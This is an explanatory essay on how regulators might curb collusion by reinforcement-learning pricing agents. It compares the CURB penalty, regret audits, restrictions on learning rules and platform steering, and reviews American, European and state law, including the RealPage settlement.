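*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes CURB, a reward penalty that depends on how an agent reacts to its rival instead of on the price it sets. CURB assumes that agents keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, an assumption that later studies of Q-learning dispute.

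CURB sorts the rival's recent prices into low ones, which count as defections, and the rest. It then compares the prices the agent charged right after a defection with those it charged at other times:

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_{p}\big|\Pr(p\mid\text{rival defected})-\Pr(p\mid\text{rival did not})\big|$$

This total variation distance, $TV$, is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. The agent's reward is its profit minus $\nu\cdot TV$, where $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

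Suppose an agent charges 1.775 in 90% of periods after its rival sets a high price, but in only 20% of periods after a low one, and charges 1.466 the rest of the time. The distance between these two responses is 0.7. Profit in the tests is expressed as a share of monopoly profit, so a penalty strength of 0.2 takes away 14% of monopoly profit in every period, even when nobody has cut a price. That is about half of what the agent gains by colluding at 1.775.

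A theorem supports the method in markets with two agents. A threat deters undercutting only if it costs the undercutter something, so an agent that makes one must price differently after a cut. The distance must be at least

$$\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta}{R}$$

where $\Delta$ is the discounted profit the undercutter loses through the punishment and $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits. If CURB misclassifies at most a share $e$ of the rival's prices, with $e$ below $\varepsilon/2$, then a penalty strength above $R/(\varepsilon-2e)$ rules out any stable pair of strategies that relies on punishment.

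Sivachandran and Paleja tested penalty strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, well below the required strength. On the usual price grid, $R$ is almost exactly the monopoly profit. Two agents that charge 1.775 and would punish a price cut by charging the Nash price forever have an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.30, so the required strength is about 3.4. Since $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 1, the required strength is never much below 1.

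The theorem also may not describe how a Q-learning agent learns. Its proof treats the penalty as the same whatever price the agent charges, so the penalty doesn't change which price ranks highest. The proof then compares whole strategies and assumes that the agent has found the best one after the penalty. A Q-learning agent revises one cell of its table at a time and never compares whole strategies.

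The theorem also doesn't guarantee competitive prices. If two agents each charge the monopoly price whatever the other does, they never retaliate and incur no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge this and add a second component, belief injection. Every 100 periods, the program adds to each agent's training five invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond.

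### How well CURB worked

The combination worked well in simulations when the penalty was strong enough. Without CURB, two Q-learning agents in the example market charged about 1.82 on average over 20 runs. With penalty strengths of 0.2 and 0.5, they averaged 1.473 and 1.475, almost exactly the Nash price. A strength of 0.05 made little difference. With three sellers, a strength of 0.2 removed only part of the extra profit, while 0.5 removed nearly all of it.

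CURB also worked in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities instead of prices and defect by producing more than usual. At a strength of 0.5, it reduced the profit gain to zero. Hiding the rival's exact output from the agents, an alternative from earlier work, reduced the gain only partly. Agents that used neural networks instead of tables also colluded much less under CURB.

At a strength of 0.2, the penalty alone removed part of the extra profit, and belief injection alone removed hardly any. In a separate test at 0.5, Sivachandran and Paleja forced one agent to cut its price, and a rival trained with only the penalty did not react. The penalty can therefore stop retaliation, but getting prices down to the Nash level also took belief injection.

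### Where cost and demand return

Whether CURB needs the competitive price depends on how the designer defines a defection. One definition that Sivachandran and Paleja describe compares the profit a price can bring with the Nash profit, which requires the same information as a competitive benchmark. In their tests, a price counted as a defection if it was below the rival's median price over the last 500 periods, which requires only a record of prices.

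The median has a different weakness, which is that a change in cost can register as retaliation. Suppose marginal cost rises from 1 to 1.2 and two competing firms raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.650. Once the new price fills more than half of the 500 periods on record, the old price falls below the median and counts as a defection. Each firm's own price was also low in those periods, so the measured distance is close to 1, although neither firm retaliated. At a strength of 0.2, the penalty takes about a third of each firm's profit until the old prices drop out of the record. The penalty might not change their prices much, since it doesn't depend on the current price, but the firms would have reason to object. The tests of CURB kept costs fixed, so they did not cover this case.

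Belief injection needs more information, because the program has to give the agent the profit it would have earned by undercutting. Sivachandran and Paleja calculate this from the market's profit formula. A real firm would need to know its own marginal cost and estimate demand, but it wouldn't need its rival's cost, which makes the task easier than calculating a Nash price.

Errors in the demand estimate then enter the agent's training. If both agents charge 1.775, an agent that cuts its price to 1.60 actually earns 0.353 instead of 0.322. If the firm overestimates $\mu$ by 20%, so that customers seem less sensitive to price, the agent's profit from that cut in the invented experience is only 0.329, and it learns of almost no gain from undercutting.

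### Auditing a seller's own data

The audit that Hartline and colleagues proposed measures how much more a seller could have earned by changing its prices while its rivals kept theirs. They call this amount calibrated regret. For a seller with marginal cost $c$, it is

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t(p)$ is what the seller would have sold in period $t$ at price $p$. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price the seller charged with another, for example every 1.775 with 1.60. The formula uses the replacements that would have added the most profit.

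In the example market, a firm at the Nash price has no regret when its rival charges the same. If both charge 1.775, each has a regret of 0.031, the one-period gain from undercutting. At a common price of 1.563, regret is only 0.0026, about 1% of profit. Because regret shrinks quickly near the Nash price, the audit is much better at finding large overcharges than small ones.

A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a seller with private information can evade it. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and customers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The first seller can recognize customers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller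 passes the simpler test. Its calibrated regret is still positive, because replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised profit.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simple measure also fails without private information. One seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices, and both sellers still pass.

### What the audit needs

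The regulator needs a log of the seller's prices, its sales, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price, but no demand formula or information about rivals. The regulator uses the probabilities to estimate sales at other prices. If the algorithm had a 10% chance of choosing a price, each sale at that price counts ten times, to represent the periods when the algorithm charged something else.

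The audit works only if the agent keeps experimenting. In the 2024 version, the agent had to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. The 2025 version drops this condition but assumes that the seller would have sold as much as possible at any untried price. Since customers never buy more at a higher price, that limit is its sales at the next lower price it tried. Based on its data, a firm that always charged 1.473 and sold 0.471 units might have sold just as many at 1.970 and earned 0.457 instead of 0.223, so it would fail the audit even if it was competing. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they want the seller to provide the evidence that it competes.

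Hartline and colleagues also give a formula for how much data the audit needs. Suppose the audit should fail the two agents at 1.775 and pass sellers with half their regret, with a 5% chance of error, and each of the 15 prices has at least a 1% chance in every period. The formula then gives about 670 billion periods. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they acknowledge that the requirement is large. Their simulations used a million periods, but even with that many, the audit seems practical only for sellers with a great many transactions.

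The seller's cost is the harder problem. The regulator sets a range of plausible costs, so it doesn't need the exact one, and the audit uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. The next table shows the results for an agent whose true cost is 1 when it and its rival both charge 1.775.

| Highest cost in the range | Measured regret |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.031 |
| 1.10 | 0.016 |
| 1.20 | 0.006 |
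| 1.35 | 0 |

An audit with a cost range that reaches 1.35 has the same error as inferring cost from price under the Nash assumption. If the range extends to 1.20 instead, two firms with a cost of 1 can charge 1.650 with no measured regret, the same price that a benchmark based on a cost of 1.20 would allow.

This also happened in a simulation by Hartline and colleagues. Two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, it would pass if the regulator considered 0.30 plausible. The seller hadn't lied, since its algorithm used the true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside software suppliers to record the costs that firms enter.

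The audit therefore removes the need to estimate demand and rivals' costs, but it still requires a limit on the firm's own cost. Sellers can also fail the audit simply because their software is bad at finding profitable prices. Hartline and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem, because good algorithms are readily available.

### Restricting how agents learn

A regulator could avoid auditing prices by allowing only learning methods that can't collude. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a large class of these methods. An agent in this class learns to stop charging any price that did worse than some other price in nearly every past period. In a symmetric market with logit demand, two such agents eventually charge prices within two grid steps of the Nash price almost all the time. On the usual grid, this range is about 1.40 to 1.55.

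The reason is a chain of eliminations:

1. No rival on the usual grid charges more than 1.970, and the best reply to 1.970 is about 1.68. Higher prices always earn less than 1.68, so both agents stop using them.
2. The highest price left is then about 1.68, and the best reply to that is 1.56. Both agents drop the prices above 1.56.
3. The next limits are 1.51 and 1.49, and so on toward 1.473. A similar process removes prices that are too low.

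Nobody has to calculate the Nash price. Each agent needs only its own profits, the profits it would have earned at other prices (or a good estimate of them), and a price grid with values above and below the Nash price.

Methods that drive calibrated regret to zero belong to this class. Two sellers in a symmetric market of this kind would therefore end up close to the Nash price if this regret, measured at their true costs, vanished. Methods that only do as well as the best single price don't necessarily belong. Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers using such methods can reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers have to buy from one of them.

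An agent can belong to the class even if it remembers past prices, for example by keeping separate records for each pair of last period's prices, as Calvano and colleagues' agents do. Q-learning is outside the class because it counts future profits. It can learn that a price cut leads to a less profitable situation, and so avoid a cut that would raise its profit immediately. Nisan and Zerah see the lack of foresight as the main limitation of their agents.

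This rule would require pricing software to be short-sighted. That may be acceptable for a shop with plenty of stock, but if an airline's agent ignored later sales, it would price badly even without a rival. A firm would also earn less by using a short-sighted agent if its competitors could use agents that plan further ahead, so the regulator would have to check which agents all the firms use. The price guarantee covers two identical firms, not markets where costs or products differ.

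### Rewarding relative profit

Another way to discourage collusion is to reward an agent for earning more than its rival. Suppose its reward is its own profit minus a share $w$ of the rival's profit. The condition for the competitive price becomes

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-(1-w)\,q}$$

With $w=1$, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. But the price falls to 1.25, far below the Nash price of 1.473, and each firm's profit falls by 45%.

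With $w=0.5$, competing agents charge 1.33, which is still too low. Collusion also remains possible, because two agents at the same price each keep half of their profit as reward and so still do best together at the monopoly price. The discount factor needed to sustain 1.775 with the grim-trigger strategy rises from 0.24 to 0.53, which is still well below the usual 0.95. The rule harms competing firms without reliably stopping patient ones from colluding. It also requires each firm to know its rival's profit, and therefore its rival's cost and sales.

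### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can change how sellers compete by choosing which of them to show customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules for making this choice, including one that uses current prices and another that also uses past prices. The platform does not need to estimate costs or demand to apply them.

Suppose the platform in the example market shows only the cheaper seller and picks one at random when prices are equal. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns 0.276 on average, but one that slightly undercuts the other earns 0.551. Undercutting doubles its profit, as in a market for identical products, so competition pushes prices toward marginal cost.

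However, customers lose one of the two products, and they are better off than under ordinary competition only if the remaining product's price falls below about 1.30. The rule also does not account for quality, so the platform always hides the better product if it costs more.

Sivachandran and Paleja compared CURB with both platform rules, but they trained the agents under each rule and then tested them in the ordinary market. Their results therefore show how long the effect lasts but don't show how well the rules work while in force. With the rule based on current prices, average profits were only 7% of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level, but the two sellers' average prices were 1.446 and 1.720. Customers are about as well off at those prices as if both sellers charged 1.55, so the profit figure understates the harm. With the rule based on past prices, average prices were 1.516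 and 1.567.

In related work, Brero and colleagues had the platform learn its own rule. Sivachandran and Paleja note that either approach requires a central platform with power over the market. Sellers with their own websites have no such platform.

### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high without retaliation if one seller sticks to a fixed plan (see the section on choosing a benchmark). *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) gives an example.

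A simple version works in the example market. One firm, the leader, always charges 1.640, and its rival, the follower, learns that its best reply is 1.545. The leader earns 0.237, a little more than the Nash profit of 0.223, and the follower earns 0.295. Both prices are too high, although neither firm has threatened the other. The table shows how this pair would fare under a benchmark, a penalty on retaliation and an audit.

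| Rule | Leader at 1.640 | Follower at 1.545 |
|---|---|---|
| Price benchmark of 1.473 | Overcharge of 0.167 | Overcharge of 0.072 |
| CURB's penalty on retaliation | No penalty | No penalty |
| Regret audit, cost known to be 1 | Regret of 0.017 | No regret |
| Regret audit, cost between 1 and 1.2 | Regret of 0.0005 | No regret |

CURB's penalty doesn't apply to either firm because neither changes its price in response to the other. Belief injection might teach a learning leader to charge less, but it can't affect a firm that keeps its price fixed.

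The audit can detect the leader, because the leader would have earned more at about 1.50 given the follower's price. Hartline and colleagues make the same point about Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, where the follower would pass but the seller that manipulates it would fail. Two domination-avoiding agents could not stay at these prices, because the leader would learn to stop charging 1.640.

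It is less clear whether the leader is colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that a leader who commits to a high price looks the same as an ignorant seller who charges too much by mistake. The review classes both as non-competitive and the follower as competitive. Customers still overpay the follower by 0.072 per unit, and only the price benchmark detects this.

That advantage depends on an accurate benchmark. An estimate of 1.563, which is 0.09 too high, would still flag the leader but would miss the follower. If the regulator assumed a cost of 1.2, the benchmark would be 1.650 and miss both firms, and the audit would find almost no regret. Against this kind of pricing, the benchmark and the audit both fail because the regulator knows too little about cost.

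## Who may set the benchmark, and what competition law allows

Sellers usually know more about their costs than anyone else, but competition law restricts how they may jointly use that knowledge. A firm can cap its own agent's prices with little legal risk, whereas rivals that agree on the same cap may break American law even if the cap equals the competitive price.

### A firm that caps its own agent

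Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applies to agreements between separate firms, so a firm may limit its own prices. Recent laws on pricing software mostly don't restrict such firms either. California's law covers only algorithms that separate firms share, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) notes that a New York landlord may still use software built on data from its own properties if it doesn't share the data.

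Voluntary caps will appeal mainly to firms that already compete. Such a firm loses nothing by capping its agent at the correct benchmark, and it gains some protection against an agent that learns to overcharge, as well as evidence to show an authority if its prices look suspicious. A firm whose agent colludes would give up substantial profit. If both firms in the example market charge 1.775 and one caps itself at 1.473, the other's best price is then 1.473 too, and each firm's profit falls from 0.322 to 0.223.

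A firm that sets its own cap is the first to learn of its cost increases, so it can correct the cap quickly. A mistake in the cap also reduces its profit less than the same mistake in a rule that applies to all firms. If one firm holds itself to a price of 1.381 and its rival is free to respond, the firm gains some of the rival's customers and its profit falls by about 9%, compared with 18% when a regulator holds both firms to that price.

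But the firm also decides how high the cap is. It could set the cap at 1.80, which wouldn't affect an agent that settles at 1.775, and still truthfully tell customers that it caps its prices. Publishing the figure could make things worse, because rivals would learn how much the firm is prepared to charge. A firm that wants credit for its cap would do better to file the figure and the calculation behind it confidentially with an authority.

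### A vendor that serves rivals

Many firms buy their pricing software from a vendor that also serves their competitors. A vendor that sees every seller's costs and sales could calculate the Nash price, which no seller can do from its own data. But if the sellers all agree to use the vendor's figure, they may have agreed on a price, and American courts do not accept the defense that the price was fair.

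In *United States v. Trenton Potteries* (1927), companies that made 82% of the country's bathroom fixtures had fixed their prices and argued that the prices were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that this was no defense, because a reasonable price can become unreasonable when conditions change, and the government and the courts could not keep checking it from day to day. A benchmark that sellers control can go out of date in the same way.

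Agreements on maximum prices are illegal too. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), about 70% of the doctors in an Arizona county belonged to a foundation that set the maximum fees they could claim for patients with certain insurance plans. Doctors could charge less, and the foundation argued that the limits saved money. The Court ruled against it four to three. It warned that a maximum can be a disguised agreement on a uniform price, or become one later. It added that even if a fee limit was useful, the insurers could set it instead of the doctors.

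The best-known recent case concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the American market for such software. In the complaint published with the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the federal government and ten states alleged that competing landlords sent RealPage detailed data on their rents and future vacancies, knowing that the software would use it to recommend rents to their rivals.

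The software also used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and a price ceiling. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes the allegation that the software never recommended a rent below the floor but did recommend rents above the ceiling. A benchmark based on rivals' prices can hold rents up if the software enforces the floor but not the ceiling.

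RealPage disputes that its software raised rents. ProPublica quotes the company's lawyer as saying that RealPage's use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. It also reports prosecutors' account of a landlord that raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither claim shows how large any overcharge was, because that depends on what rents would have been without the software.

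### What the RealPage settlement would do to a benchmark

Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the settlement. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Three of its terms matter here:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the landlord's own nonpublic data.
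- RealPage may train its models on other nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It may not use nonpublic data to calculate a market rent.
- Limits on price increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own.

These terms would also restrict a benchmark meant to keep rents competitive. RealPage could not use competing landlords' current private data to estimate a competitive rent. A cap on increases without a matching limit on decreases would seem to break the symmetry rule, even though it could only lower rents. RealPage also couldn't choose one cap for all its clients. It could still calculate a benchmark from advertised rents, but those may already be above the competitive level.

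One exception resembles Shleifer's yardstick, which compares across separate markets. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, the software may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It must not give two owners in the same area the same borrowed data.

The settlement binds only RealPage, and only for up to seven years. Renters sued separately, and Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million. Because these cases settled, no court had to decide what a competitive rent would have been.

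### A platform that limits its sellers

American law is more lenient when a company limits the prices of firms it supplies or hosts. In *State Oil v. Khan* (1997), a fuel supplier sold petrol to a station at 3.25 cents a gallon below a suggested retail price. The station could charge more but had to give the supplier the whole excess. This was a reward penalty with a rate of 1, so the station had no reason to exceed the suggested price.

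The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts should weigh the effects of such limits case by case, an approach called the rule of reason, instead of condemning them all. It reasoned in part that a supplier can use a maximum price to stop a dealer with local market power from overcharging customers. An online marketplace that caps its sellers' prices could probably make the same argument.

However, a platform's preferred price may not be the competitive one. Suppose a platform takes a fixed share of its sellers' revenue. In the example market, revenue is highest when both sellers charge about 1.73, more than halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. A platform that cared only about this month's commission would set the cap there. One that worried about losing customers to another website would set it lower, but not necessarily at 1.473. A platform that also sells its own products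 competes with its sellers, so a cap agreed with them would be more like the one the Arizona doctors adopted.

### Excessive prices in Europe

A regulator can impose a benchmark without any agreement between sellers. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, competition authorities can also act against a high price as such, but only if the firm charging it is dominant in its market.

The test for excessive pricing comes from the European Court of Justice's *United Brands* judgment (1978). An authority first compares the price with the cost of production to see whether the difference is excessive. If it is, the authority then asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products.

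The European Commission lost that part of the case because it had not examined the company's costs. It had relied largely on the low price of the same bananas in Ireland, where the company said it lost money. The Court also noted that Chiquita bananas cost about 7% more than those of the main competitors, a difference it did not consider automatically excessive.

A long British case shows how hard the two comparisons can be. In 2012 Pfizer sold Flynn, a smaller company, the British rights to an epilepsy drug and continued to make it. Flynn dropped the brand name, which took the drug out of the price controls for branded medicines. The price the National Health Service paid for a pack of 100 mg capsules then rose from £2.83 to £67.50.

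The Competition and Markets Authority fined both companies in 2016, using a benchmark of cost plus a 6% return on sales. The companies wanted the capsules compared with a tablet version of the drug, which cost the health service more. The authority doubted this comparison because the tablet's price might also have been too high.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the finding of unfair pricing in 2018 because the authority's benchmark reflected an idealized form of competition rather than the real market, and because the authority had taken too little account of the tablets. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that an authority doesn't have to calculate a hypothetical competitive price and may rely on costs, but must fairly consider the comparisons a firm puts forward. The authority issued a second decision in 2022. In 2024 the Tribunal criticized parts of that decision, but reached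 its own conclusion that the prices were unfair and imposed fines of almost £70 million.

The example market illustrates the Tribunal's objection to an idealized benchmark. If an authority allowed marginal cost plus a 6% return on sales, its benchmark would be 1.064, while competing firms charge 1.473. The British authority's benchmark was less strict because it included a share of the companies' common costs. Using comparators risks setting the benchmark too high, as the authority feared with the tablets.

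The test is poorly suited to pricing agents. Two agents that charge 1.775 exceed the Nash price by about 21%, whereas the drug's price had risen more than twentyfold. An authority would also have to show that the sellers were dominant, separately or together. Without dominance, it would need evidence of coordination. Schlechtinger and colleagues conclude that European and German cartel law generally does not prohibit a collusive market outcome if nobody can identify such coordination.

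### High prices and emergencies in the United States

American antitrust law does not generally forbid a high price. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court wrote that charging monopoly prices is not illegal in itself, and that the chance to do so attracts the businesses and risk-taking that lead to innovation. An American regulator therefore needs authority from a separate law to enforce a benchmark, as FERC has for electricity.

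A state that passes such a law has to do more than approve the industry's own figures. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California enforced the resale prices that wine producers filed with it, without reviewing whether they were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the state's involvement did not protect this arrangement from antitrust law. A regulator that adopted a software vendor's benchmark without checking it could face the same objection.

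Many states' price-gouging laws limit prices during emergencies, often using the seller's own past price as the benchmark. In California, for 30 days after the authorities declare an emergency, sellers of necessities such as food, fuel and building materials may generally charge no more than 10% above their earlier price. A seller that can prove its costs rose may charge up to 10% more than the total of its new cost and usual markup. A seller that did not offer the product before the emergency may charge up to 50% above its cost.

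The table applies these limits to the example market, as if its product were a necessity:

| Situation | Limit | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Firms competed before, cost unchanged | 1.620 | 1.473 |
| Agents charged 1.775 before, cost unchanged | 1.953 | 1.473 |
| Firms competed before, cost rises to 1.2 and they can prove it | 1.840 | 1.650 |
| Firms competed before, cost rises to 1.2 and they can't prove it | 1.620 | 1.650 |
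| New seller with a cost of 1 | 1.500 | 1.473 or less |

The third row treats the usual markup as a fixed amount. If it is a percentage, the limit is even higher.

The 10% rule works fairly well for its purpose, which is to stop sudden increases over a short period, but it can't deal with an overcharge that began before the emergency. Agents that already charged 1.775 could raise their price to slightly above the monopoly price. The rule has a practical advantage over European law, since a seller can calculate the limit from its own records before it sets a price.

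### Laws on pricing software

None of the main recent American measures on pricing software compares prices with a competitive benchmark. They restrict the data that rivals share or the ways in which they coordinate. This was their position in early November 2026:

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Shared algorithms that use competitor data, if they are part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces a seller to adopt the recommended price | In force since January 2026 |
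| New York's rent law, subsection 2 | Helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software for this | In force |
| New York's rent law, subsection 3 | Setting rents on the recommendation of coordinating software | A court has blocked the attorney general from enforcing it |
| New Jersey's FAIR Act | Landlords' use of coordinating services | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| RealPage's federal settlement | Use of nonpublic data and one-sided price limits | Approved in May 2026 |

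The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more parties, that draws on competitor data to influence a price. A shared cap based on rivals' data would fit this definition even if it only lowered prices. Using the cap would be illegal only if it involved a conspiracy or coercion. A marketplace that expelled sellers for exceeding its benchmark might come close to coercion, although a maximum price is not obviously a recommended price.

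California's lawmakers dropped an earlier plan for an outright ban on algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The final law covers public data too (Alston & Bird, 2025), so a firm can't escape it just by taking its rivals' prices from their websites. A court still needs evidence of a conspiracy or coercion.

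New York's rule went further, and a federal judge blocked part of it on September 29, 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that subsection 3 would have stopped a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had analyzed only public rents. The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably restricted more speech than necessary. It called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026) reports that the attorney general has asked the court to reconsider and that RealPage opposes the request.

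A direct limit on prices might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a ban on recommendations. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court distinguished ordinary price regulation, which limits what a shop may collect, from rules about how a shop describes its prices. It saw ordinary price regulation as regulating conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech. A price cap could still be harder to pass in a legislature than a ban on recommendations.

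New York's law also exempts products used to set rent limits under the state's rent-stabilization laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*. In New York City, a public board decides each year how much those rents may rise, so the benchmark is again a past price.

Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024 also targeted pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, as Chica and colleagues note. It did not pass, and she reintroduced it in 2025.

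### Should authorities judge price levels?

The main argument for judging price levels is that rules on data and coordination do not address the problem that Calvano and colleagues found. Their agents use only past prices, which are often public, and each firm can run its own software. None of the measures in the table would clearly apply to two such firms, even though their customers would pay as much as if the firms had agreed on the price.

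Some critics of the RealPage settlement also think it relies too heavily on the type of data used. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, who objected that firms can fix prices with public data too. His complaint is about coordination rather than high prices as such, so it supports a broader ban on shared algorithms at least as much as it supports a benchmark.

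On the other hand, a firm knows whether it has made an agreement with a rival, but it can't know what competitive price an authority will calculate years later. The Pfizer and Flynn case took 12 years from the price increase to the 2024 judgment. In that time, a pricing agent that changes its price hourly would set more than 100,000 prices. Fear of a mistaken fine could also lead honest firms to charge too little or avoid risky markets.

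Hartline and colleagues present their audit of sellers' data as a partial way around this. Failing the audit would be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is, so the authority wouldn't have to judge whether each price was reasonable. But if the authority knows little about a seller's cost, it would have to investigate which costs are plausible in that market. This would bring back part of the inquiry the Court wanted to avoid in *Trenton Potteries*.

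The objections apply more strongly to fines for past prices than to a benchmark that a regulator publishes in advance with a margin for error, because firms know the published limit before they set their prices. Setting such a benchmark requires good cost data and legal authority, which a sector regulator is more likely to have than a general competition authority.

A general authority could use a rougher benchmark to decide which markets to investigate. A mistaken investigation is costly for an honest firm, but usually much less costly than a mistaken fine or a price cap set below its costs.
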